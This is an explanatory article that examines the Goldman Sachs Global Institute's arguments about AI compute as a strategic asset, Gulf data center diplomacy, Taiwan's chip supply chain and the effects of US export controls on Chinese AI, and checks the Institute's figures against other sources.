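# The Goldman Sachs Global Institute on compute, semiconductors and the US-China technology race

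## The Institute and its case that compute is a strategic asset

The Goldman Sachs Global Institute, a unit of the New York investment bank, advises clients and publishes essays and reports on geopolitics and technology. Jared Cohen, the bank's president of global affairs and a former chief executive of Google's Jigsaw unit, runs it with George Lee. Since 2023 the two have argued that the computing power behind artificial intelligence is a strategic asset, that the United States leads China in it for now, and that the lead depends on finding enough chips, buildings and electricity.

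### Who is making the argument

The Institute is separate from Goldman Sachs Research, the division that writes forecasts for investors. It states in a disclaimer at the foot of its papers that Research did not produce them and that the authors' views may differ from those of other parts of the bank. However, Cohen and Lee take their growth estimates from Research, and the Institute's largest piece of modeling starts from Research's projections for Nvidia, the chip designer. A headline such as PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Could Give Small Nations More Influence* (2026) does not identify which unit did the work.

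Goldman Sachs has a financial interest in the Institute's argument, because a bank that arranges finance for data centers does better when its clients build more of them. On its *Global Institute* web page, the bank promises clients "analysis and commercial opportunities", and a link near Cohen's essays leads to an investment banking page about finding capital and energy for AI. In November 2026 the bank's chief executive, David Solomon, told a conference that investor demand for AI infrastructure had held up through recent market swings, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs CEO Says AI Investment Demand Held Firm Amid Market Swings* (2026). The bank's interest doesn't refute anything Cohen and Lee write, but it is a reason to check their numbers against those of people who don't sell the financing, especially since the two tend to conclude that the world needs more data centers, in more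 countries.

The magazine *Foreign Policy* has published several of Cohen's essays on the subject, and in April 2025 he was the guest on its podcast episode *The Geopolitics of AI*. The Institute sponsored the podcast series, according to the show notes.

### Chips, training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference. Both training and inference use compute, the processing capacity that chips in data centers supply. Most of it comes from graphics processing units, or GPUs, which perform many calculations at once. Nvidia designs most of the GPUs used for AI, but it depends on factories in Taiwan and on Dutch machines to make them. The industry measures a data center's size by the electricity it draws. A big one draws hundreds of megawatts,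 while a typical nuclear power plant produces a gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts.

In *The generative world order*, Cohen and Lee (2023) compare training to capital expenditure, because a company pays for it up front, and inference to the cost of goods sold, because the company pays for it every time a customer uses the product. They add that inference can run on less advanced chips, which weakens any policy that relies on withholding the newest ones.

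### A scarce input

The argument starts in that December 2023 paper. Cohen and Lee cite a Goldman Sachs Research estimate that wide adoption of AI could raise global output by nearly $7 trillion over ten years, and they say the gains will depend on energy, compute, data and models.

Compute was visibly in short supply. The leading GPU makers were reporting data center sales up 250% or more in a year and still could not fill their orders. Companies and governments began hoarding, buying or leasing chips they had no immediate use for. Some feared export controls, while others assumed the technology would matter so much that not having chips was the bigger risk. The hoarding worsened the shortage and was a change from the cloud era, when customers could rent processing power by the hour. The United Arab Emirates, which makes no chips, bought thousands of advanced ones.

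Cohen and Lee therefore conclude that countries with privileged access to the best computing power will keep "outsized geopolitical influence". They acknowledge that the best chips will matter less if small, specialized models turn out to handle most useful tasks.

### What it costs, and how fast it wears out

By 2026 the Institute had put a price on the asset. Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, begin with projected sales of Nvidia's data center chips, assume that Nvidia takes 75% of all spending on compute, and then work out how many buildings and how much power those chips would need. One of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, on their assumptions, costs $80,500 and draws 3,000 watts. At $15 million per megawatt of data center, and $2,500 per kilowatt of new generation, that single chip calls for another $45,000 of building and $7,500 of power supply, before any allowance for cooling.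 Summed over the world and six years, the baseline looks like this, in billions of dollars:

| | 2026 | 2031 | Total 2026–2031 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 494 | 1,127 | 5,098 | 67% |
| Data centers | 232 | 436 | 2,147 | 28% |
| Power | 39 | 73 | 358 | 5% |
| All | 765 | 1,636 | 7,603 | 100% |

Lee and Greenbaum stress that this is a framework for testing assumptions, not a forecast. They consider the useful life of the chips the most influential assumption. It is usually put at four to six years, compared with roughly 20 for the building around them. An operator who wants to keep 600,000 GPUs running must buy 100,000 replacements a year if each lasts six years, and 150,000 if each lasts four. At $80,500 per GPU, the difference is about $4 billion a year for that operator. Lee and Greenbaum estimate the effect across the industry at hundreds of billions of dollars.

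Lee and Greenbaum's claim that chip life affects the total capital outlay most is plausible, but they argue for it without calculating it. Their table on chip life holds chip purchases fixed at $5,098 billion and varies only depreciation, the part of the purchase price that owners write off each year. Owners would write off $3,989 billion by the end of 2031 with a three-year chip life and $2,226 billion with a seven-year life. That difference matters a great deal for profits but doesn't change the capital outlay. Lee and Greenbaum do recompute the outlay for different building costs. The six-year bill for data centers rises from $1,574 billion at $11 million per megawatt to $2,720 billion at $19 million.

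Compute is an unusual strategic asset because, unlike oil, chips have a short useful life even if a country stockpiles them. GPUs that a government stockpiled in 2023 will reach the end of a four-to-six-year life between 2027 and 2029, and whoever controls the sale of replacements can decide each time whether to supply them. Lee and Greenbaum note that rents for Nvidia's older A100s and H100s are still high enough to suggest a life of five or six years or more, although a general shortage of capacity could also explain the rents.

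### Electricity as the limit

Power is only 5% of the bill in that table, yet Cohen treats it as the thing most likely to stop the United States. He argues this most fully in *How AI could impact geopolitics* (2024), a Goldman Sachs podcast episode recorded in November 2024. Cohen said the country had about 3,000 of the world's 8,000 data centers, with less than 3% of their space empty. Operators had designed most of them for ordinary cloud computing, so they were unsuitable for AI hardware, which uses far more power in the same space. (Lee and Greenbaum later gave figures of 5 to 15 kilowatts for a rack of ordinary cloud servers and 130 to 200 for a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.) Refitting old sites was too expensive or impossible. New ones would need steady power from gas or nuclear plants, which the country has, but often in places where nobody can get permission to transmit it to a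 data center. Cohen estimated that the United States needed at least 35 gigawatts of extra supply and had 12 to 18 months to decide where to build.

The count of data centers is the weakest of these figures because it treats a small server hall and a giant AI cluster as equal. By that measure, the United States has 38% of the world's total. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put the US share of high-performance AI compute in 2025 at around 75% in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The 35-gigawatt figure may be too low. Dividing Lee and Greenbaum's $358 billion for power by their $2,500 per kilowatt gives about 143 gigawatts of new generation, though that covers the whole world up to 2031.

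In *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the U.S. and China*, a February 2026 essay for TIME, Cohen contrasted American bottlenecks in electricity generation and transmission with China's construction of coal, nuclear and renewable plants. That construction could leave China with 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, about four times the combined output of all US nuclear plants.

China cannot get nearly enough chips to use 400 gigawatts of spare electricity for AI. On Lee and Greenbaum's assumptions, that much power would run about 110 million Rubin GPUs, which would cost some $9 trillion, more than the whole world's build-out in their baseline. Cohen's own essay cites an estimate that China's output of leading-edge AI chips is 3% of the American total, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that China already has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce.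 Unlike the United States, China is short of chips rather than power, so its surplus electricity threatens the American lead only if its chip output rises greatly.

### Data center diplomacy

If the United States cannot build everything at home, it needs what Cohen calls an overflow option. Cohen calls the policy data center diplomacy. *Geopolitics Of AI Infrastructure Becomes Next Debate* (Durden, 2024) reproduces a summary for clients in which Cohen described it as choosing willing and trusted partner countries, pooling public and private money, and dealing with the security risks in advance.

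On the podcast, Cohen discussed three groups of countries that could host the capacity and was not enthusiastic about any of them. Cohen expected other democracies, such as Canada, Australia, France and the Nordic countries, to stay loyal, but said they have the same local politics as the United States and a poor record of building large projects quickly. Parts of the Global South, including Indonesia and Malaysia, offer cheap, steady power, but Cohen thought it very unlikely that they would keep the capacity away from China. The Gulf states have energy, land, money and governments that build fast, but Cohen worried that in ten years a great deal of valuable compute would be in countries whose largest trading partner is China. Cohen guessed that the United States would use a mix of the democracies and the Gulf, leaning toward the Gulf under Donald Trump.

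The Institute calls Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates geopolitical swing states, a category it uses throughout its work. Such countries are not great powers but have something both Washington and Beijing need, so they can side with either, issue by issue. Britain, the Emirates, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and India led the 2023 paper's list, and several were included because their companies control a step in making chips. A year later Cohen was talking mainly about countries with power and capital. Sovereign wealth funds manage roughly $11.3 trillion, and five of the ten most active are in the Gulf, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Goldman Institute calls for 'data center diplomacy'*.

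On advanced AI, however, Cohen thought the swing states could no longer shift between the United States and China. No one can build a leading data center without GPUs, and the US government decides who may import them. The Gulf states therefore faced "a binary choice" between the American and Chinese camps in the short and medium term.

### How building abroad has gone

In the best outside check on the economics, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the lifetime value of the same 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. They found that delay matters more than any other cost a government can influence. A one-year delay reduces the value of a US site, about $10 billion, by about $550 million, while doubling its electricity price reduces it by $441 million. The Emirates came first, at 22 months from approval to running chips, and the United States second, at 24.

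Cohen was right that the Gulf builds fast. But the Emirates' advantage in value over the United States is only 3.5%, and the model leaves out the war with Iran. Adding a six-month wartime delay, higher construction costs and war insurance puts the Emirates 1.7% behind the United States, and in a long war they drop to sixth place. The results for the democracies are mixed. Germany needs 42 months, and South Korea, which Cohen's client summary listed as a promising host, needs 40. Amazon and Anthropic, however, had nearly 500 megawatts running in Indiana within 18 months, and Finland and Canada would overtake the United States if American projects were delayed by a year.

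That last result is the strongest support for an overflow option, since local opposition to data centers in the United States is growing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree with Cohen that the country cannot build everything itself, but disagree about where else to build. They argue for a loose coalition of democracies with the Gulf in a supporting role, partly because the Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, against 4,300 in the United States. Their model, as they admit, relies on public data and contestable assumptions, so its ranking of countries deserves more trust than its percentages.

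There are few results so far. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, as described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Almost a year and a half later, its first 200 megawatts were still only "expected to operate in 2026", according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). That is 4% of the campus, and less than 1% of the 35 gigawatts that Cohen said the United States needed. Gulf power is also limited. The full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the Emirates' current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

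On March 1, 2026, during the war, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the region. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* treats the attack as a warning about overseas sites in general. Cohen had worried on the podcast about whether the Gulf would still be loyal in a decade, but the attack came within 16 months and from a neighbor, Iran. By September the Emirates were quietly revising the Abu Dhabi plan, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the report as saying that a network of smaller, hardened sites would replace the single campus. Dispersing and hardening the sites adds expense and probably delays, which would weaken the Gulf's selling point of speed.

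The Gulf governments have not backed out. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, told the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah that its plans for more than six gigawatts were on schedule despite the war (*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, 2026). But through 2025 the United States held its lead with compute located overwhelmingly within its own borders. Cohen's claim that it could not keep that lead for long without foreign sites remains a forecast.

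The "binary choice" has held up better, at least for the most advanced chips. According to an essay in Foreign Affairs, Trump agreed in 2025 to sell them to both Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, and the Saudis won final approval for tens of thousands that November. Cohen had expected chips to be part of a bargain in which Saudi Arabia recognized Israel, but the US approved the sale without that recognition. The Institute wrote in Goldman Sachs' *Navigating Tomorrow* (2025) that the conflict in the region may have halted further agreements to recognize Israel.

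The Gulf countries also had some leverage, because in the same deals they promised to invest tens of billions of dollars in AI in the United States. Cohen and Lee (2025), in *The New Wealth of Nations*, call such money "instrumental capital", meaning state funds that seek both a return and political influence. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, by Jim Lee (2026) for the trade paper DIGITIMES, says that by November 2026 Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues still describe Gulf ties to the Chinese government as uncomfortably close. The choice Cohen describes also stays binary only while no Chinese supplier can offer comparable chips in quantity.

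## Taiwan, TSMC and the chip supply chain

Washington can decide who imports the best GPUs because Nvidia is an American company. But the factories that make Nvidia's chips are in Taiwan, which China claims, and they rely on machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. In his February 2026 TIME essay, Cohen cited this supply chain to argue that no country can become entirely self-reliant in AI.

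### From a design to a chip

Nvidia's engineers produce files that specify where each of the 208 billion transistors in a Blackwell GPU goes. Nvidia sends these files to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design. Engineers fit each design to one foundry's process, so Nvidia would have to redo much of the work to switch foundries. A rival foundry would also need years of practice to get enough working chips out of each batch. In 2023 Cohen and Lee wrote that no other company could match TSMC in both the quantity and quality of its high-end chips.

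TSMC starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimeters across, and uses lithography to print the circuit on it. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and projects a pattern onto it from a master copy. The light changes the coating wherever it lands. A developing fluid then washes away part of the coating, leaving a stencil.

The wavelength of the light largely determines how fine the pattern can be. The previous generation of machines uses light of 193 nanometers (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter), while extreme ultraviolet lithography, or EUV, uses 13.5. This light is hard to make and handle. A laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, creating a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb it, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it depends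 on what Cohen calls German and Japanese subcomponents. For example, the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf supply the mirrors and the laser.

Cohen and Lee put the price of an EUV machine at $330 million or more, which fits ASML's newest model better than the standard ones TSMC was using at the time. ASML is a chokepoint because TSMC would have no other supplier if ASML stopped selling and servicing the machines, not because of their price, which TSMC can afford.

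Etching cuts the stencil's pattern into the wafer, using reactive gases to eat away the material that the stencil leaves exposed. The factory then strips off the stencil, adds a new layer of material and repeats the process dozens of times over about three months. American and Japanese companies dominate etching, chiefly Lam Research and Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Etching is a weaker chokepoint than lithography because a foundry that loses one supplier can try another, so Washington and Tokyo would have to act together to cut a customer off.

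Cohen's short version leaves out advanced packaging, a late step in which TSMC mounts the finished GPU next to stacks of memory so data can pass quickly between them. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan too, which matters for any plan to move production elsewhere.

### Can anyone do it alone?

No country is self-reliant in chips today. Cohen makes the stronger claim that none can become so, but he gives less support for it. The United States has the designers and much of the etching equipment, but it has no maker of EUV machines and only a small part of the leading-edge manufacturing. China leads in legacy chips and dominates critical minerals, and Cohen himself writes that it has "overcome multiple chokepoints". A government willing to spend enough for long enough might get closer to self-reliance than he allows, but it would have to replace several companies that each spent decades learning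 to do one thing, and catch up with competitors that keep improving.

Cohen had worried about the cost of diversifying supply chains since the Institute's first weeks. In a 2023 CNN interview, *How Goldman Sachs is navigating a more turbulent world*, he said that tension in the Taiwan Strait drew a lot of attention, but that governments' push to diversify supply chains, including for semiconductors, was the more immediate economic concern. He feared that a country's political ambitions would exceed what was economically possible.

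A Goldman Sachs report that reached the press on December 7, 2026 argues that if no country is self-sufficient, the suppliers it calls AI swing states should gain influence. *Non solo Cina e Usa* (Zapponini, 2026) lists Taiwan first among those with chipmaking abilities that are hard to replicate, but a Chinese summary, CFi.CN's *高盛报告：AI繁荣有望催生新型地缘政治权力玩家* (2026), leaves Taiwan off its list. The term resembles the Institute's own "geopolitical swing states", but both outlets credit the report only to Goldman Sachs, so it may not represent the view of Cohen and Lee.

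### Memory and cloud as the next chokepoints

Cohen forecast in the TIME essay that supply-chain chokepoints would shift during 2026, with cloud infrastructure and memory, especially high-bandwidth memory, "coming to the fore".

High-bandwidth memory is stacked memory that sits beside the GPU. GPUs sit idle while they wait for data, so a shortage of memory limits AI just as a shortage of GPUs does. Only three companies make it in large volumes: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. That is few enough to create a chokepoint. Cohen was right about the memory's importance, but by February 2026 he was describing the present more than predicting the future. The United States had restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. Memory prices were climbing steeply by the end of 2025, and that December Micron announced that it would stop selling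 memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply AI customers.

The cloud half of the forecast is harder to judge because Cohen didn't say who would be able to cut off whom. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out most of the world's cloud capacity, which gives Washington potential leverage over everyone else's access. But the clearest disruption of 2026 was the Iranian drone attack on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, which showed how vulnerable the buildings are, a different problem from a supplier withholding service. Subsea cables are another physical weakness, and *Digital Chokepoints* (Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache, 2026) points out that just a few hundred of them carry the data flows behind AI, cloud services and finance.

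In October 2026, *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reported a Goldman warning that the power grid was becoming AI's biggest bottleneck in the United States. This warning, again, had no clear link to the Institute. It doesn't contradict Cohen, because a bottleneck is not the same as a chokepoint. Memory can be both scarce and withheld by foreign suppliers, but they can't use a slow American grid to cut the country off.

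### How much Taiwan makes

Cohen and Lee wrote in 2023 that Taiwan "manufactures 68% of semiconductors globally" and 90% of the leading-edge ones that advanced AI needs. They gave no source for either number.

The first figure can't be right as written. Taiwan can't have two-thirds of the whole chip market, because South Korean companies make most of the world's memory chips and firms such as Intel and Texas Instruments make their own designs in their own factories. The figure fits the foundry market, which counts only chips made to order for other companies. According to the market tracker TrendForce, TSMC took about 58% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2023 and its Taiwanese rival UMC about 6%, and two smaller Taiwanese foundries bring the total to roughly 66%. The paper's figure is most likely a foundry share missing its label.

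The 90% figure is better supported, though it depends on which chips count as "leading-edge". The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade group, had estimated that in 2019 Taiwan held 92% of the world's capacity for logic chips (which calculate rather than store data) below 10 nanometers, and South Korea held the other 8%. For the GPUs that the Institute cares about, dependence on Taiwan is if anything closer to total, because TSMC makes Nvidia's best ones.

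TSMC has grown more dominant since then, and its share of foundry revenue reached about 70% by the middle of 2025. That figure includes its factories in Japan, China and the United States, but most of its output, and nearly all of its most advanced chips, still came from Taiwan.

TSMC's American factories are in Arizona. The first began volume production in late 2024 with a process a generation behind TSMC's best, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made there. TSMC originally planned for 20,000 wafers a month at that site. That is 240,000 a year, or about 1.4% of the roughly 17 million wafers TSMC could process worldwide in 2024, including those for older kinds of chip. Early Blackwell wafers also had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

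In March 2025 TSMC raised its intended investment in Arizona to $165 billion, and the following month it said that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips would be there once the expansion was complete. The remaining 70% would be in Taiwan and at TSMC's other sites, so Arizona could keep some essential American users supplied in a crisis but couldn't replace Taiwan.

### Three attempts to spread the risk

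The US government has tried subsidies and coalitions. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered $39 billion in incentives for making chips in the United States. Recipients had to accept limits on expanding production in countries such as China and Russia. The sum is small compared with TSMC's planned investment in Arizona alone, so it makes more sense as a way to attract private investment than as the main source of funding.

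In March 2022 President Joe Biden reportedly proposed a group called CHIP 4, made up of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It was meant to isolate Beijing, diversify supply and protect companies' intellectual property. Cohen and Lee reported at the end of 2023 that it had not made significant progress. The group also did not include the Netherlands, where the only maker of EUV machines is based.

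The latest coalition is Pax Silica, which Cohen describes as the State Department's flagship effort on AI and supply-chain security. He presents it as a sign that the West is filling its gaps, but he names no factory or contract that has come out of it. Given CHIP 4's record, his claim needs that kind of evidence.

### The silicon shield

Taiwan makes the world's most important chips, and its leaders, including Tsai Ing-wen when she was president, have called the semiconductor industry a "silicon shield" that protects the island from aggression. Cohen and Lee contrasted this view with a report from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which argued that TSMC could make a Chinese attack more likely, because Beijing might want to control the company as leverage over others.

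The shield argument contains two claims. The first is that an attack would hurt China, because Chinese industry needs Taiwanese chips and a war would stop the factories. The second is that a war would hurt the United States and its allies so badly that they would defend Taiwan, and that Beijing knows this. The first claim has weakened because American export controls already deny China many of the best chips TSMC makes, so China has less to lose than before 2022. The second has grown stronger as AI companies have come to depend on the GPUs TSMC makes.

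The opposing argument depends on Beijing gaining something from the attack. If the gain is a working TSMC, Cohen's own account of the supply chain is a good reason for doubt. A captured factory would still need ASML's technicians and spare parts, along with etching tools from the United States and Japan, and those governments could cut them all off. It would also need TSMC's engineers to keep working. The argument is harder to dismiss if the gain is leverage, which Beijing could get without running the factories. A blockade that stopped chips from leaving the island would hurt the United States more than China at the leading edge, because China is already partly cut off.

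Cohen and Lee present the shield argument and then the Council's objection without taking a side, and move on to the Netherlands. China has not invaded Taiwan while TSMC has led the industry, but it also didn't invade in the decades before that, when Taiwan had no such shield, so the historical record doesn't settle the question either.

Both arguments also assume that chips weigh heavily in Beijing's decision. In the Goldman Sachs Global Institute's *Elizabeth Economy on Competition with China*, a March 2025 interview, Economy gave an account in which chips hardly figure. She is a China scholar at the Hoover Institution and a former adviser at the US Department of Commerce, and the Institute notes in a disclaimer that the views are hers. Some analysts, she said, see little difference between Xi Jinping's position on Taiwan and that of his predecessors, and so think military action unlikely.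 Economy thought Xi was more motivated and more prone to take risks. Xi has named reunification, a goal that does not depend on TSMC, as one of fourteen "must do" items for the rejuvenation of the Chinese nation.

Economy mentioned TSMC only when she discussed the United States. Biden had indicated that the United States would come to Taiwan's aid against an invasion, while Donald Trump had declined to say whether it would. Trump was pressing Taiwan to raise defense spending to 10% of its economic output and TSMC to invest more in America. Economy said he might be setting terms for American support, or he might be reducing America's reasons to give it.

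On the first reading, advanced factories in Arizona help secure Taiwan's protection. On the second, each one that opens weakens the shield. That effect should be small while Taiwan makes most of the leading-edge chips, but it would grow if TSMC carried out its plans. Economy didn't choose between the two readings, and she noted that Trump's advisers disagreed about Taiwan.

Economy also explained why so many people watch 2027. The Chinese Communist Party will hold its 21st congress that year and could give Xi a fourth five-year term as general secretary. She suggested that if reunification has made no significant progress by then, Xi may want the ability to act during what could be his last term. She gave 2027 as a date for having that capability and did not predict an invasion. But 2027 is well before TSMC could finish what it has planned in Arizona.

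## What export controls have done to Chinese AI

The United States has used its hold on the chip supply chain against China since 2018. It first targeted individual companies. The Commerce Department put Huawei, now China's leading designer of AI chips, on its Entity List, which required American sellers to get a license to supply it. In 2020 the department extended the requirement to any foundry worldwide that used American tools or software to make chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Nearly every advanced foundry uses such tools, so Washington could now stop a Taiwanese company from selling to a Chinese one.

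### From listed companies to limits on chips

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began controlling technology exports to China as a whole. It restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. Washington also persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to bring their equipment rules into line. Cohen and Lee describe the strategy as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a short list of technologies.

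A chip fell under the 2022 rule if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Regulators score calculating speed by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. Nvidia kept the chip's calculating speed the same but cut the speed of its data link from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. It sold this version in China as the A800, and later did the same with the newer H100.

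On October 17, 2023, the department dropped the data-link test. It kept the limit of 4,800 and added a second measure, the score divided by the chip's area, to stop buyers from getting around the rule with many smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has fast memory that makes it useful for inference.

Since then Washington has alternately tightened and loosened the rules. The Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 and introduced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, which the Trump administration rescinded that spring. The Trump administration also stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again in August in return for 15% of the proceeds, and in December agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, whose performance score of about 15,800 is more than three times the 2022 limit. In November 2026 a scandal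 broke over whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had passed Nvidia chips on to China. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, quotes the congressman Gregory Meeks as saying that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had earlier denied any diversion, admitted under oath on December 1 that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Two days later Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but still allow H200 sales case by case. The Chip Security Act covers tracking chips after sale, and the MATCH Act covers equipment that allied countries sell. Lawmakers had moved to add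 all three in July, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, so the scandal sped up a response that Congress had already prepared. None of the three had become law by December 5.

### Four premises

Cohen and Lee never write out the reasoning behind the controls as an argument, but it needs four premises:

1. Advanced AI requires a great deal of compute.
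2. Only leading-edge chips can supply that much compute.
3. The United States and its partners control the chokepoints in making those chips.
4. China cannot replace the suppliers at those chokepoints in time.

Weaker chips can do the same work as leading-edge chips if the buyer links enough of them together, so the claim about leading-edge chips is too strong. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Huawei processors into one system, which draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. China has the electricity for that. But a country without leading-edge chips needs many more chips, so the controls work only if they also limit how many China can make or buy.

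Control of the chokepoints depends on allies whose companies lose sales when exports are restricted. The Dutch government announced its equipment controls about eight months before they took effect, and Cohen and Lee note that Chinese companies used the gap to stock up. The MATCH Act would put more pressure on the allies, and they are resisting. At a meeting of European trade ministers on November 30, 2026, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands in opposing the bill, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in publicizing the dispute, but it was relaying a report by Politico, and it quoted the EU's trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, as having "serious concerns" about the bill.

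Cohen and Lee come closest to setting a deadline with the "inter-AI years", their term for a window of "a few years at most" in which countries can still shape the technology. A five-year delay could decide who leads if they are right about the window, but it would matter much less if the lead in AI keeps changing hands for decades.

### Scale-up, scale-down and inference

According to Cohen and Lee, whether AI will keep needing so much compute depends on which of two ways the technology develops. Under scale-up, ever larger general-purpose models take over most uses, and only a few organizations can afford the data centers to build them. Under scale-down, smaller models tuned for particular tasks handle most uses. They treat scale-up as the default because models had kept improving with size for a decade, but they think it could stall if returns diminish or new training data runs short.

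The controls matter more under scale-up, because a government that can withhold GPUs can decide who builds the best models. Under scale-down, a country with older chips can still do most of what it wants. Cohen and Lee point out that legacy chips already suffice for missile guidance. They also expected inference, which older chips can handle, to become the larger part of AI spending, which would also weaken the controls.

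The point about inference has held up less well than the rest. To answer a request, a chip has to read the model's numbers from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than processor speed. The controls now also cover the fastest memory. Serving millions of users also takes a very large number of chips, even if each one is modest. A shift to inference therefore means that China doesn't need the best processors, but it still needs fast memory and large numbers of chips, and it is short of both.

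### What the Institute concluded, 2023 to 2026

In December 2023 Cohen and Lee wrote that China's progress in hardware had continued, "if at a slower pace". As evidence of progress they cited Huawei's Mate 60 Pro smartphone, which went on sale that autumn. Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, developed the phone's main processor, a 7-nanometer chip, and the Chinese foundry SMIC made it. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it used older foreign equipment already in the country, which can print such fine patterns only by exposing a layer several times. Each extra exposure raises the cost and the chance of a defect.

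Cohen and Lee were wrong to write that the two companies had shown they could make hardware comparable to Nvidia's A100 and to identify "this chip" as the one in the phone. A phone processor and the A100 are made with the same class of manufacturing process but otherwise have little in common. The A100 covers about 8.3 square centimeters and the phone chip about 1.1, and a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Suppose a factory leaves an average of one defect in every two square centimeters. If the defects fall at random, the chance that a chip has none is *e* to the power of minus half its area in square centimeters, which is 58% for the phone chip and less than 2% for the A100. (Makers rescue many damaged AI chips by switching off the faulty part, so the real difference is smaller.) Huawei did have an AI processor that people compared with the A100, the Ascend 910B, and Cohen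 and Lee may have confused it with the phone chip.

The Mate 60 Pro was also weaker evidence against the controls than Cohen and Lee suggested. Analysts had found a 7-nanometer SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, before the October rules. The phone showed that the equipment controls came too late to keep China from 7 nanometers. Cohen and Lee themselves raised the separate question of whether China could make more advanced chips without new foreign machines.

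The Goldman Sachs Global Institute cited a 51% fall in US semiconductor exports to China as evidence that the controls had hurt. Exports fell from $6.4 billion in the first eight months of 2022 to $3.1 billion in the same months of 2023. That figure is almost useless as a measure of the effect on AI, because it covers every kind of chip exported from the United States, while Nvidia's GPUs are made in Taiwan. Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose from $5.8 billion to $10.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024. Chinese labs could still legally buy Nvidia's A800 for most of the period in which US chip exports halved.

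China responded with its own export controls on gallium, germanium and graphite, minerals whose supply it dominates. Cohen and Lee considered its greater push for self-reliance more significant, but China's control of minerals has given it more leverage than this ranking implies. In July 2025, the United States lifted a new license requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service.

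By November 2024 Cohen was more impressed with the American position. On the Goldman Sachs podcast he said that the technology contest with China had "ended in a tie" before generative AI gave the United States "a lifeline". He attributed this advantage only partly to export controls, which had left Chinese labs without enough GPUs. He also said that the labs did not want to train on the whole internet, that Beijing governed their models very restrictively, and that entrepreneurs were not flocking to China. He warned, however, that Chinese developers were making their models more efficient out of necessity.

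Elizabeth Economy, a guest interviewed by the Goldman Sachs Global Institute in March 2025, was more guarded and said the success of the controls was difficult to assess. She said they had limited China's easy access to the most advanced chips, but China had stockpiled chips and equipment, found workarounds, and sped up its investment in an industry it already meant to build.

Cohen took a similar position in February 2026, writing that the restrictions had so far constrained China's AI industry but that China had overcome several chokepoints, which he doesn't name. China evaded at least one important chokepoint rather than overcoming it. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that Huawei had used front companies to obtain more than two million TSMC-made processor dies for its Ascend chips. A die is the piece of silicon that does the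 calculating. The Ascend 910B uses one and the 910C uses two, so the roughly 1.5 million of these chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026 needed about 2.4 million dies. The supply from TSMC would cover most of them.

### Three percent, or five times

Cohen writes in the same essay that estimates put China's production of leading-edge AI chips at 3% of US totals, and that public data suggests the best American chips are five times more powerful than the best Chinese ones. "US totals" must mean chips that American companies design, since the factories are mostly in Taiwan.

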